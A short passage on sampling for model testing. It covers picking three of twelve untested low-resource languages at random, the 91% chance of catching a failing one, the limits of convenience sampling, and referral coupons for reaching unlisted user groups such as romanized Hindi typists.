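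The developer in the plan left out 12 low-resource languages and cannot afford to test them all. It could choose three at random. If six of the 12 had language-specific failures, there would be a 91% chance of choosing at least one of those six, although the testers would still have to find the failure. That probability would not apply if the developer chose the three languages whose testers are easiest to recruit, so it could infer less about the other nine. A random choice also cannot include a stratum that nobody has listed, such as people who type Hindi in Latin letters. To find such groups, the developer could ask each added tester who else uses the model in ways the team has not tried, and provide a few recruitment coupons to pass on to those people.
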